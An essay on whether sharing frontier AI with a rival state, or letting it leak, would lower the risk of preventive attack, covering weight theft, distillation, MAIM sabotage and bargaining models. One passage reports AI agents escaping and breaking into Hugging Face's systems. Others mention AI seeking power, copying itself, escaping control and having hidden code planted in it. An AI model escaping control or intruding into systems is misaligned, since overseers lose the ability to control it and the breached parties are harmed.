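# Sharing Frontier AI with Rival States, or Letting It Leak, as a Way to Avert Conflict

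## What would be shared with a rival, and what fear is it meant to ease?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. American companies make the strongest of them, and Chinese companies trail by a matter of months. Writers on AI and international security have asked what would happen if that gap grew very wide. A government that expects a rival to pull far ahead and stay there might attack while it still can. One suggested remedy is diffusion, the spread of AI capability from the state in front (the leader) to the state behind (the laggard), whether by gift, sale, publication, copying or theft. Most sources take the leader to be the United States, and the laggard is usually China. A laggard with nearly the same technology has less to fear from the leader, and so less reason to attack. Critics answer that the leader would be strengthening an adversary and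 usually could not take the technology back.

### The fear of falling too far behind

The worst case for a state that has fallen behind in AI is a rival with a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for an advantage great enough to allow "complete world domination", as Mateusz recounts in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines it as the ability to secure preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. A state that could win most disputes this decade but expects its rivals to catch up in the next would not have a decisive strategic advantage under this definition, despite its large lead.

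A large lead still raises the leader's bargaining power, meaning what it can obtain in negotiation given how it would fare in a war if talks failed. Mateusz distinguishes this from the ability to dictate the result with losses the leader would accept. A large lead might get the United States better terms from China, or even better odds in a war, without giving it that ability. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan, but failed to get the government it wanted in either country.

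People who expect AI to do what such superiority did not point to its possible capabilities and to how fast a lead could grow. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), lists four capabilities that enthusiasts expect from very advanced AI: military and cyber attacks that other states could not parry, defences that would stop even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating an adversary's politics. If AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, a small lead may also compound into a very big one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the extreme version, an "intelligence explosion" in which each generation of systems helps to build a better one, so that one state gains its advantage before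 the others can respond.

There are good reasons to doubt that this would work against a nuclear power. The political scientist James Fearon, in the same volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that no AI could give its owner a reliable disarming strike or a perfect missile defence. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off the network, and the attacker can never hold a realistic rehearsal. Fearon's argument is strong on AI's capabilities but less conclusive about how governments will behave, because they act on their beliefs. Mueller points out that a false belief that a rival will soon be superior could lead a state to attack as readily as a true one.

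Such an attack is preventive, meaning that a state attacks now because it expects to be much weaker later. In a pre-emptive attack, by contrast, the attacker thinks the other side is about to strike first. Mueller uses "preventive attack" broadly to include missile strikes on data centres, cyberattacks, sabotage of chip factories or power lines, and the assassination of researchers.

Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a case of strategic desperation that ended in a disastrous war. That summer the United States cut off Japan's oil. Japan's navy was living on its reserves while American shipyards built a fleet that Japan could not hope to match, so Tokyo lost bargaining power with every month of talks. Washington might have promised generous treatment in return for peace, but nothing could have held it to that promise in 1943, with the new fleet at sea and Japan's reserves gone. Japan's leaders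 attacked in December. Renewed oil sales would have eased the pressure, but would also have fuelled Japan's war in China. A leader considering whether to share AI faces a roughly similar choice, because sharing could ease a rival's fear but also make the rival more dangerous.

The American promise faces a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because a party cannot bind itself to keep its word once power has shifted. Better information does not solve this problem. Patell and Guest credit Robert Powell, a theorist of international bargaining, with the standard example, in which talks collapse into conflict even though each side knows everything relevant about the other. They think AI would make the problem harder. A penalty that looks heavy enough today to deter a state from breaking its promise might look trivial once AI had made that state immensely rich, and the officials who made the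 promise may by then have left office or changed their minds.

A laggard would attack over AI only if it believed that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leader is on course to get one, and that the leader would use it against the laggard's survival. Patell and Guest observe that doubt about any of these lowers the danger. Promises of restraint address the third belief, while diffusion addresses the second by narrowing the leader's actual lead. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) suggests that an AI system that would give its owner a decisive advantage over rivals with today's technology might not give one over rivals that are only slightly behind.

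### Five things that can spread

"Sharing AI" can mean at least five different transfers, and they leave the recipient in very different positions.

The most limited form of sharing is access to a hosted model. The developer keeps the model on its own computers, and the customer sends in questions or tasks over the internet and gets back results, such as computer code or the analysis of documents. Kyle Chan told a US House committee, in testimony published by Brookings, that most of the top American models are available only in this way (Chan (2026), *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). The developer can refuse a request or close the account, and an army could hardly base its plans on a service that its adversary can switch off in a crisis.

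Hosted access can still give a rival lasting capability through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chan notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented large distillation campaigns, some run through scattered networks of accounts that hid who was using them. Anthropic attributes those it found to several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek. Chan regards the campaigns as serious but does not think they explain Chinese progress. Distillation improves a model only up to a point, and the Chinese laboratories have published innovations of their own.

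Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines without permission and adapt it to new purposes. RAND, in a report on protecting weights from theft, calls them a developer's "crown jewels" because they are the product of all its spending on data, computing and research. According to an interview with the security researcher Sella Nevo (80,000 Hours, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*), training GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million and Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a large model usually cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the words and word fragments that such models process. Those models and figures are now out of date, but anyone who steals or is given the weights still avoids the cost of training. The weights don't provide the next model, however, so the copy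 falls behind as the frontier advances.

Algorithmic knowledge is the know-how to design and train models. A state needs it to build the next model, and it also helps the recipient get more out of the hardware it already has. According to Chan, Chinese laboratories, short of chips, have relied on designs that activate only part of a model for each token and on number formats that give up a little precision to save a lot of computing resources. This knowledge spreads through research papers, technical reports and conversation. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) mentions Silicon Valley house parties where employees of competing firms let information slip. Algorithmic knowledge is probably the hardest of the five for a government to police. American companies have already cut back on what they publish, mostly for commercial reasons.

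Chips, unlike model weights, are physical objects that a seller can count. Chips and the data centres that house them make up compute, which a state needs both to train new models and to run the ones it has. Goldstein and Salib point out that a country with the world's best model but 10,000 times less compute than its rival could run only one copy for every 10,000 the rival ran, so a gift of weights alone might barely change the balance of power. The leader can stop the next shipment of chips, but Chan finds that American export controls, while slowing Chinese AI in the near term, have also pushed Beijing into a national effort to make its own chips, which took nearly 41 per cent of the Chinese market in 2025. A Chinese company can also use chips that never enter China by renting computing time in a data centre in Malaysia.

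Trained people know things that papers leave out, such as which approaches failed and how to keep a very large training run from going wrong. A laboratory that hires them can repeat work it has only read about and make better use of any weights or chips it gets. Such people also come from outside the United States. By Chan's account, Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Researchers keep what they have learned even if a government restricts their visas and jobs.

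The kinds of sharing that would most reassure a rival are also the hardest to reverse, which is awkward for anyone who wants to use diffusion to keep the peace. Hosted access is the easiest for a leader to withdraw, so it does little to calm a laggard that fears dependence. Weights and know-how would calm it more, but the leader can't take them back once the laggard has them. Chips fall somewhere in between, since the leader can cut off new supplies while the recipient keeps using the old ones.

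### Offering and tolerating

A leading state can openly agree to share its technology with a rival, or it can say nothing while the technology leaks, and most arguments about diffusion depend on which of these the writer means.

The leader makes an offer openly, so it can tell the laggard what it will provide and attach conditions, such as inspections or limits on military use. Mueller, who counts technology exchange among the ways to reassure a rival, advises that rewards tend to work best when the benefits continue over time and depend on good behaviour. That advice suits a continuing supply of chips or a hosted service better than a one-time transfer of model weights. The recipient may still distrust the offer, because it cannot easily tell whether it is getting what was promised. Goldstein and Salib raise the possibility that a state would secretly develop a better model and share an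 inferior one.

Under toleration, the leader knows that its rival steals weights, smuggles chips or distils its models, but does little to stop this, says nothing and asks for nothing in return. The idea depends on the laggard being willing to let the leader get there first. Mueller, without endorsing toleration, suggests that China might be such a "fast follower", content to let the Americans reach advanced AI, then collect the results by espionage and put them to better use. Attacking American laboratories would then be self-defeating, because it would destroy the source of what China was stealing. But the laggard cannot be sure that the leaks will continue, and the leader has obtained no promise and no right of inspection.

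Some diffusion is neither deliberate sharing with a rival nor letting the technology leak. If a leading state tries hard to stop theft and fails, it has not tolerated the theft, but the gap still narrows. A company that publishes its model weights acts openly but sets few conditions, and it gives the technology to every other state and to private groups, not just to the rival.

Diffusion is meant to remove the lagging state's motive to attack. Goldstein and Salib argue that if both superpowers obtained the most powerful systems at the same time, the existing balance of power would survive and neither would have to choose between attack and submission. Copying a model also costs the leader almost nothing and leaves its own copy intact.

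Mueller, however, warns that sharing technology may reduce a rival's hostility but also tends to increase its ability to attack. A leader that hands over weights or know-how permanently gives up bargaining power in exchange for future conduct it may be unable to enforce. If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, the fear this is meant to relieve also has little basis.

### The American and Chinese positions in late 2026

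American policy at the end of 2026 is nearly the opposite of sharing. To keep the country's lead, the government bans sales of the most advanced American AI chips to China (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). In November the Bureau of Industry and Security announced limits on renting such chips through third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Yet since December 2025 the government has allowed sales of the H200, an advanced Nvidia processor, to approved Chinese buyers (ChinaTechNews, *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls*, 2026). In September China's commerce ministry called distillation a normal technique, accused Washington of seeking a monopoly in computing power, and pointed out that Chinese open models are available to American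 firms too (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). It also said it was willing to talk. Chips and export controls were still in dispute when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

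## How likely is an attack to stop a rival's AI programme?

A leader that hands over technology accepts the downsides whether or not its rival would have attacked, so the case for diffusion needs an estimate of how likely an attack is. An attack could mean a hacker sabotaging a training run or a missile hitting a data centre, and the chances of these are very different.

### When war would be most likely

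In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, could lead states into preventive war. They identify variables that raise or lower the pressure to attack and work through three scenarios. According to the newsletter Import AI, they think an attack is most likely when a government's leaders expect four things together: explosive economic growth from AGI, a decisive military advantage, rapid change, and lasting gains for whoever gets there first.

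A government that doubted any of the four expectations would have a reason to wait. If China expected an American lead to disappear within two years, it would do better to catch up than to start a war. Slow change would give it time to build weapons, find allies or negotiate. If AI brought economic growth but had little military use, China would be relatively poorer but still able to defend itself. Import AI describes an uncomfortable choice, because teaching governments how powerful AI may become could shape these expectations and make an attack more likely.

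Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The revised version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks in general.

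The leader is more likely to attack than the laggard. This is a problem for advocates of diffusion, who want to calm a laggard that might attack to prevent a monopoly. For example, the United States might have AGI, see that China is about to build its own, and strike Chinese data centres to keep its monopoly. A government thinking this way would be unlikely to offer to share, and a leak that brought China closer to AGI might even hasten the strike.

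### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Attacks short of war may be much more likely. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect great powers to sabotage any rival that makes a bid for AI dominance. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state with the only superintelligence could develop weapons faster than others could respond, or might lose control of the system and endanger every country. Its rivals could not accept either outcome, so they would disable the project before it was finished. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also argue that sabotaging such a project is much easier than protecting it, so a government considering a bid for dominance should expect to fail and may decide not to try.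 They call this balance mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the AI powers.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions. It begins with spying on a laboratory's messages and its employees' devices. A rival might then use insiders or hackers to corrupt the training data, tamper with the weights or make chips fail more often. Large training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the victim might blame bad luck. More open cyberattacks could target a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes are higher still, though Hendrycks and colleagues think they are probably unnecessary, and a wider conflict is at the top.

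Nothing can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier proposals for preventive attacks. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, but they also cite one that did: Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. These cases are better evidence that a state would attempt covert sabotage than that it would start a war. Iran also had no nuclear weapons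 with which to retaliate, unlike the United States or China.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in one respect, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate for an attack that everyone would recognise, whereas a state under MAIM has to act against a project that has not yet harmed anyone. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that the leader could add computing power in steps too small to seem to justify a response. Delaney also gives the reply that unclear limits can still deter. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but the uncertainty restrains it. A rival that began with minor sabotage would also show the leader what it would not tolerate, leaving time to negotiate before the conflict escalated.

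Other critics reject threats of preventive war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

Sharing would address only part of the fear behind MAIM. With its own copy of an American system, China would have less reason to fear American domination. But it might still fear that the Americans would lose control of theirs, and that fear alone could motivate sabotage.

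### Why racing would be dangerous

Some Americans want their country to race for superintelligence because they believe whoever has it first will dominate everyone else. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to develop AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions motivating such a race also make it extremely dangerous.

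They grant, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. If those assumptions are enough to make Washington race, they are also enough to make Beijing consider an attack. China might judge that a limited strike on American data centres and chip factories would not lead to all-out nuclear war, and prefer the risk of striking to permanent inferiority. The strike could use cyber, conventional or even tactical nuclear weapons.

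Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States could race without a serious risk of war:

- China might not realise what superintelligence would mean. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race against it.
- The United States might hide its progress. This would be very hard, because China could watch energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
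- China might think it had a good chance of winning. The race would then have to be so close that the United States could not afford to slow down for safety.

Diffusion would deliberately create the last of these conditions. The authors also note that a rival might keep up by stealing an American project's results, so very tight security could make an attack more likely.

They model the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma, a situation in which each side wants to cooperate if the other will. In their example, if its rival holds back, a state gets 10 points for holding back too and 2 for racing. If its rival races, it gets 1 point for racing too and 0 for holding back. Each state therefore does better by doing what it expects its rival to do, so both states most need a way to check what the other is doing.

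This result depends heavily on the low value assigned to winning. Katzke and Futerman think even the winner would face a high risk of war, of losing control of its system, and of a small group seizing power at home. A government that dismissed these risks might value sole possession at 12 points instead of 2. It would then race whatever its rival did, so mutual trust would not stop it.

The argument is also conditional, so it does not establish how likely an attack is. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage can reject both the case for racing and the case for attacking. As evidence of how states would behave, Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This evidence is weak, since the players do not face real retaliation, and Katzke and Futerman say that Chinese policy is difficult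 to predict.

### Putting a number on sabotage

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides the MAIM argument into three claims and gives a probability for each:

- China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence (about 70 per cent). This means that the Communist Party would lose power entirely or that China would stop being a great power.
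- If China expected this, it would take action that delayed American AI development by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
- If both of these held, the United States would back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent, Delaney's estimate of the chance that threats and sabotage slow AI development by six months or more. The probabilities of the other outcomes follow from the same numbers.

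| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect disempowerment | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

The most dangerous outcome has a 17 per cent chance, but that is not the probability of war, because the United States might refuse to back down simply by continuing its work in underground or widely scattered data centres. Adding the last two rows gives a 42 per cent chance that China causes a six-month delay. Delaney's headline figure is lower because it counts only the cases in which the United States also backs down. These figures are one researcher's judgements, and a modest change in any of them would alter the total considerably.

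The actions Delaney lists range from hacking to nuclear attack, and only the milder ones would fall well short of war. Delaney thinks the more severe actions are much less likely. The mildest are cyberattacks on training runs and data centres. China might also secretly pay American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage power connections. More severe actions include frequent assassinations of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes, and tactical nuclear strikes. At the extreme, China could explode nuclear weapons high above the United States, creating an electromagnetic pulse that would destroy electronics across much of the country.

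The attacks China would be most willing to make may not do enough damage. A cyberattack might ruin a training run, but the company could restart it within weeks. Destroying several large data centres would cause a much longer delay, but the United States would almost certainly treat it as an act of war. Delaney is fairly optimistic about what the milder methods could achieve, because AI computing is concentrated in a few places. China might also plant hidden code in American models, or just say that it had, so that the US armed forces could not trust them.

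China would have strong reasons not to launch missile strikes. Its long-range missiles can carry nuclear warheads, and the United States might not be able to tell that a launch was conventional. Physical attacks on a rival's civilian AI projects would also be far outside present norms, whereas cyberattacks are already common.

It is hard to know how Washington would respond. Most Americans would probably care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI. Giving way would be easier if China also agreed to limit its programme, and the government could present the slowdown as a safety measure. But officials might see any concession as weakness, or assume China was bluffing, since it did not act on many of its past "final warnings".

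Delaney's estimate of a 25 per cent chance of sabotage is compatible with the low probability of war that Burdette and Demelash find. If nearly all of that sabotage is digital or deniable, the chance of open war could still be very small. A leading state considering whether to share its technology should not treat the 25 per cent as the chance of a war that sharing would prevent.

### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

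All of these arguments depend partly on what superintelligence could do against a country with nuclear weapons. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney puts the chance that a country with sole possession of superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage at more than 50 per cent. It might do so by outgrowing the rest of the world, inventing new weapons, or defeating its rivals' second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons a state protects so that it can retaliate after an attack. A reader who had also studied the question replied that the chance was below 10 per cent, because those forces are so hard to defeat.

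Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways AI might weaken a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Better sensors and analysis could reveal where submarines are hiding. AI might also locate every mobile missile launcher, confuse an enemy's commanders with elaborate deceptions, or improve missile defence enough to stop a retaliatory strike.

The attacker would need nearly all of this to work at once, on the first attempt. If a country has 600 warheads and a surprise attack disables 95 per cent of them, the remaining 30 could still destroy many cities. Delaney imagines an attack in which tiny drones block missile launchers with small explosions, and argues that dozens of warheads might still survive and that the victim would probably use them. Together with Fearon's points about decoys and the impossibility of a realistic rehearsal, this makes a reliable disarming strike look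 very unlikely, at least in the early years of superintelligence.

Recent events have weakened another of the same reader's reasons for doubting AI's military power, which was that it would be very hard for AI to surpass the best human hackers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By September, China's state security minister was warning that advanced American models could seriously threaten the country's critical infrastructure, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). But hacking skill is of limited use against a nuclear command system that isn't connected to outside networks.

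Secure nuclear weapons lower the risk of war in two ways. China has less reason to fear conquest if it can always retaliate, and good reason not to bomb a country that can retaliate against it. The nuclear objection therefore weakens Delaney's claims that China would expect to be disempowered and that it would act on that expectation.

Nuclear weapons would not protect China from every loss, however. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance", which would not. With much better drones and cyberweapons, for example, the United States might be able to defeat the Chinese navy near Taiwan without touching China's nuclear forces. China could not credibly threaten nuclear war over every such defeat. It might well think covert sabotage worthwhile to prevent one, but an open attack on American soil would put far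 more at risk than it could protect.

Governments may also act on a false belief, as Mueller warned. Sarah Kreps argues in the same volume that the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI. Satellites can show the size of a data centre, as Delaney points out, but not which algorithms are running inside it.

In *Infinite Potential*, RAND describes an exercise it ran about the arrival of AGI. Participants' views on whether the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage affected how seriously they considered actions that would help American AI but might destabilise relations with China. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's. Those who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

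A lasting AI monopoly may also be unlikely. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI development has no clear finish line and that competitors will copy whatever the leader achieves. The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. The report puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months, even though the United States tightened export controls in the meantime.

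A small gap may be less reassuring if AI can take over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a tenfold acceleration, which would fit a decade of progress into a year. A country that reached this point two months before its rival would make about 20 months' worth of progress at today's pace before the rival began to accelerate. It is very uncertain whether that would be enough for military dominance, but today's narrow gap doesn't rule it out.

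### What Chinese leaders appear to fear

Delaney's estimate starts from the claim that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. Chinese officials have publicly expressed several worries about AI, but this has not been a prominent one.

One worry is that AI will escape human control. A safety framework issued in September 2024 under the guidance of China's internet regulator included the risks that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. A new version a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times. Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". These statements apply to Chinese systems as much as American ones.

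In an essay on 13 September 2026, state security minister Chen Yixin came closer to naming the United States as the source of danger, singling out Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as potential threats to Chinese infrastructure. But Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, notes that Chen's main concern was social stability, which deepfakes and influence campaigns could undermine. Cyber threats came second, and he did not mention human extinction. The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (2026) describes the essay as a warning about the Communist Party's hold on power. Delaney's idea of disempowerment includes the Party losing power, but Chen was worried about unrest and manipulation, which AI much weaker than superintelligence could cause.

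In November 2026, a few days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The post cautions that the article may express only the journal's view and does not call for slower development. Some Chinese readers also take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "intelligence burst". After the summit, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "some joint guardrails", but the Chinese record gave little further detail.

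Even on the strongest reading, the *Qiushi* article is about what AI might do to humanity, so it is poor evidence that China fears American domination. Under the MAIM argument, however, a fear of runaway AI could also motivate sabotage.

Many influential people in China doubt that superintelligence is coming soon or that the American approach will pay off. The scholar Jiang Yuhao argues that huge American spending on AI has brought few productivity gains outside the technology industry, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, expects the American "AI bubble" to burst. The introduction to the translated essay adds that China's leaders seem more interested in practical uses of AI than in a race for superintelligence.

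Company leaders are somewhat more ambitious. jacquesthibs reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence, and warns that opinion could change quickly.

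Officials' use of the word "superintelligence" has become a less reliable guide to what they believe. In September 2026 Trump ordered American agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to his choice of words, but this does not mean that Beijing expects AI to surpass humans.

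A government preparing covert sabotage would have good reason to keep quiet, so public statements are an imperfect guide to its plans. But a government must make its threats known to deter a rival, and none of these Chinese statements, as reported, contains a threat against American AI projects. Delaney's 70 per cent looks high for the present on this evidence, though it allows for growing awareness in China over the coming years. If the figure were 40 per cent and the other two stayed the same, the chance of a six-month slowdown would fall from about 25 to 14 per cent. Chinese officials do express fears of unrest, cyberattacks and runaway AI, but these would mostly remain if the United States shared its most advanced models.

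## How could a smaller gap remove the reason to attack?

The strongest theoretical case for diffusion is that a leader may be unable to prevent an attack by offering the laggard trade, territory or influence while keeping its technology to itself. When power is about to shift quickly, the laggard may prefer a war it could still win to an offer of everything in dispute, so the leader has to make the shift smaller.

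### Why a generous offer can fall short

War destroys things of value, so in principle two states can always find a division that both would prefer to fighting. A common explanation for why they sometimes fail to agree on one is that each side conceals its strength or resolve, so the other offers too little. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), accepts that this happens but finds it a poor explanation of some wars. For example, Britain became surer of Hitler's aims during 1939, and what it learned made war more likely. Powell therefore studies the commitment problem separately from concealment.

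The theory concerns a declining state, which is strong now but will soon be weaker, and a rival whose power is rising. The rising state is usually the one catching up, but in the AI case it is the leader, because its lead is about to widen, and the laggard is the declining state.

The two states divide a prize in each period, and either can go to war at any time. A war settles the division for good, and each side's chance of winning depends on the balance of power when the war starts. To keep the peace, the leader has to offer the laggard at least as much as it expects to get from fighting now. The leader can concede at most all of today's prize. It can also promise a share of later prizes, but by then it will be stronger, and the laggard can count only on what it could still extract by threatening to fight. If today's whole prize and the believable part of the promise are together worth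 less than war, the laggard attacks. Both states would be better off if the leader could bind itself to keep its promise.

Powell turns this into a general condition. Let B be the present value of all the prizes, and let M₁ and M₂ be what the leader and the laggard could each expect from a war. Let d be the discount factor, the weight that a state puts on a payoff one period away. War follows if

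d × M₁(next period) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)].

The left side measures how much the leader's power grows in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, the value a war would waste. Bargaining breaks down when the leader's power grows by more than that surplus in a single period.

### A worked example

Suppose the prize stands for everything the two states dispute and is worth 1 in each period. War permanently settles who gets it and lowers each side's payoff by 0.1 in every period from then on. The discount factor is 0.9, so a prize of 1 in every period is worth 10 in total. The laggard would win a war fought today with probability p = 0.40, and a war fought in any later period with probability p′. The leader makes all the offers and never gives more than it must, as in Powell's later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*.

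If the laggard fights now, it can expect 0.40 of the prize minus the 0.10 it loses by fighting, which is 0.30 per period, or 3 in total.

If the laggard keeps the peace, it gets at most 1 today. From the next period on, the leader will offer only what the laggard could then get by fighting, which is p′ − 0.1 per period. Today, those later payments are worth 9 × (p′ − 0.1) in total. If p′ is below 0.1, fighting later would leave the laggard worse off than getting nothing, so the leader can offer nothing and the laggard will accept.

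The laggard therefore attacks if 3 is more than 1 + 9 × (p′ − 0.1), that is, if p′ is below about 0.32. In per-period terms, where c is the cost of war, the condition is p − c > (1 − d) + d(p′ − c).

| Laggard's later chance of winning (p′) | Value today of later peace | What the leader must concede today | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 3.00 | War |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 2.10 | War |
| 0.30 | 1.80 | 1.20 | War |
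| 0.35 | 2.25 | 0.75 | Peace |
| 0.40 | 2.70 | 0.30 | Peace |

The leader can concede at most one period's prize today, but a breakthrough that left the laggard with a 5 per cent chance of winning would require it to concede three periods' worth at once to prevent an attack. If sharing kept that chance (p′) at 35 per cent, three-quarters of today's prize and a quarter of each later one would be enough. The laggard would not need to trust the leader any more than before, because it could still fight tolerably well next year and the leader would have to keep conceding.

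The figure of 0.32 depends on the leader driving a hard bargain. Powell's general condition also covers the opposite case, where the laggard keeps everything saved by avoiding war later. War then follows only if p′ is below about 0.12. A breakthrough that left p′ at 0.05 would cause war in either case. Between 0.12 and 0.32, the outcome depends on how the two states bargain.

The speed of the laggard's decline matters as much as the final balance of power. Suppose the laggard's chance of winning still falls to 0.05, but over four periods instead of one, from 0.40 to 0.33, 0.25, 0.16 and then 0.05. The leader can then keep the peace throughout, although it has to concede more than nine-tenths of the prize in each of the first three periods. Sharing might therefore prevent a war even if it only slowed the laggard's decline.

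The cost of war makes little difference to the threshold until it becomes very large. At 0.3 per period, a war today would be worth only 1 to the laggard, and the leader could match that by offering today's prize alone. The laggard would then never attack, however poor its prospects, so there would be no attack for sharing to prevent. A nuclear war could easily reach that cost, so the example supports diffusion only where deterrence is already in doubt. But the cost is measured relative to the prize, so the same destruction would count for less to a government that valued the prize more highly because it thought its survival was at stake.

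### Bargaining over power itself

Powell's condition takes the shift in power as given. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why the rising state would let the shift happen. If its growth is about to provoke a ruinous war, it could give up some of the ships, troops or weapons programmes that alarm its neighbour. It would then be less able to break its word later.

Chadefaux starts with a two-period model in which a large enough shift in power causes war, then lets the states bargain over military resources as well as territory. War then never occurs in equilibrium, however large or rapid the shift would otherwise have been. The states still cannot commit to future behaviour, but the rising state can avoid war by limiting its rise now, while the other state can see it do so.

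In the worked example, the leader can therefore choose p′, the laggard's later chance of winning, and could raise it from 0.05 to 0.35 by slowing its own programme or sharing what it has. Patell and Guest likewise mention deliberately preserving a balance of AI capabilities as one way to avoid preventive war.

*Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) gives a reason to doubt that the leader could remove the reason to attack by handing over something other than AI, such as territory or conventional weapons. It models two states that may acquire a new military technology at different times. Transferring other resources beforehand changes the starting balance of power, but the technology will still shift it. The disadvantaged state will then want another transfer, and for a very powerful technology the transfers could be large enough to threaten the giver's existence. Sharing the technology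 itself reduces the shift directly.

Giving the laggard the same AI may not restore the old balance, though. Bas and Coe allow the odds of winning a war to be different when both states have the new weapon than when neither does. If two countries had identical AI models but very unequal compute, the laggard's chance of winning might be 0.20, still well below the level needed for peace.

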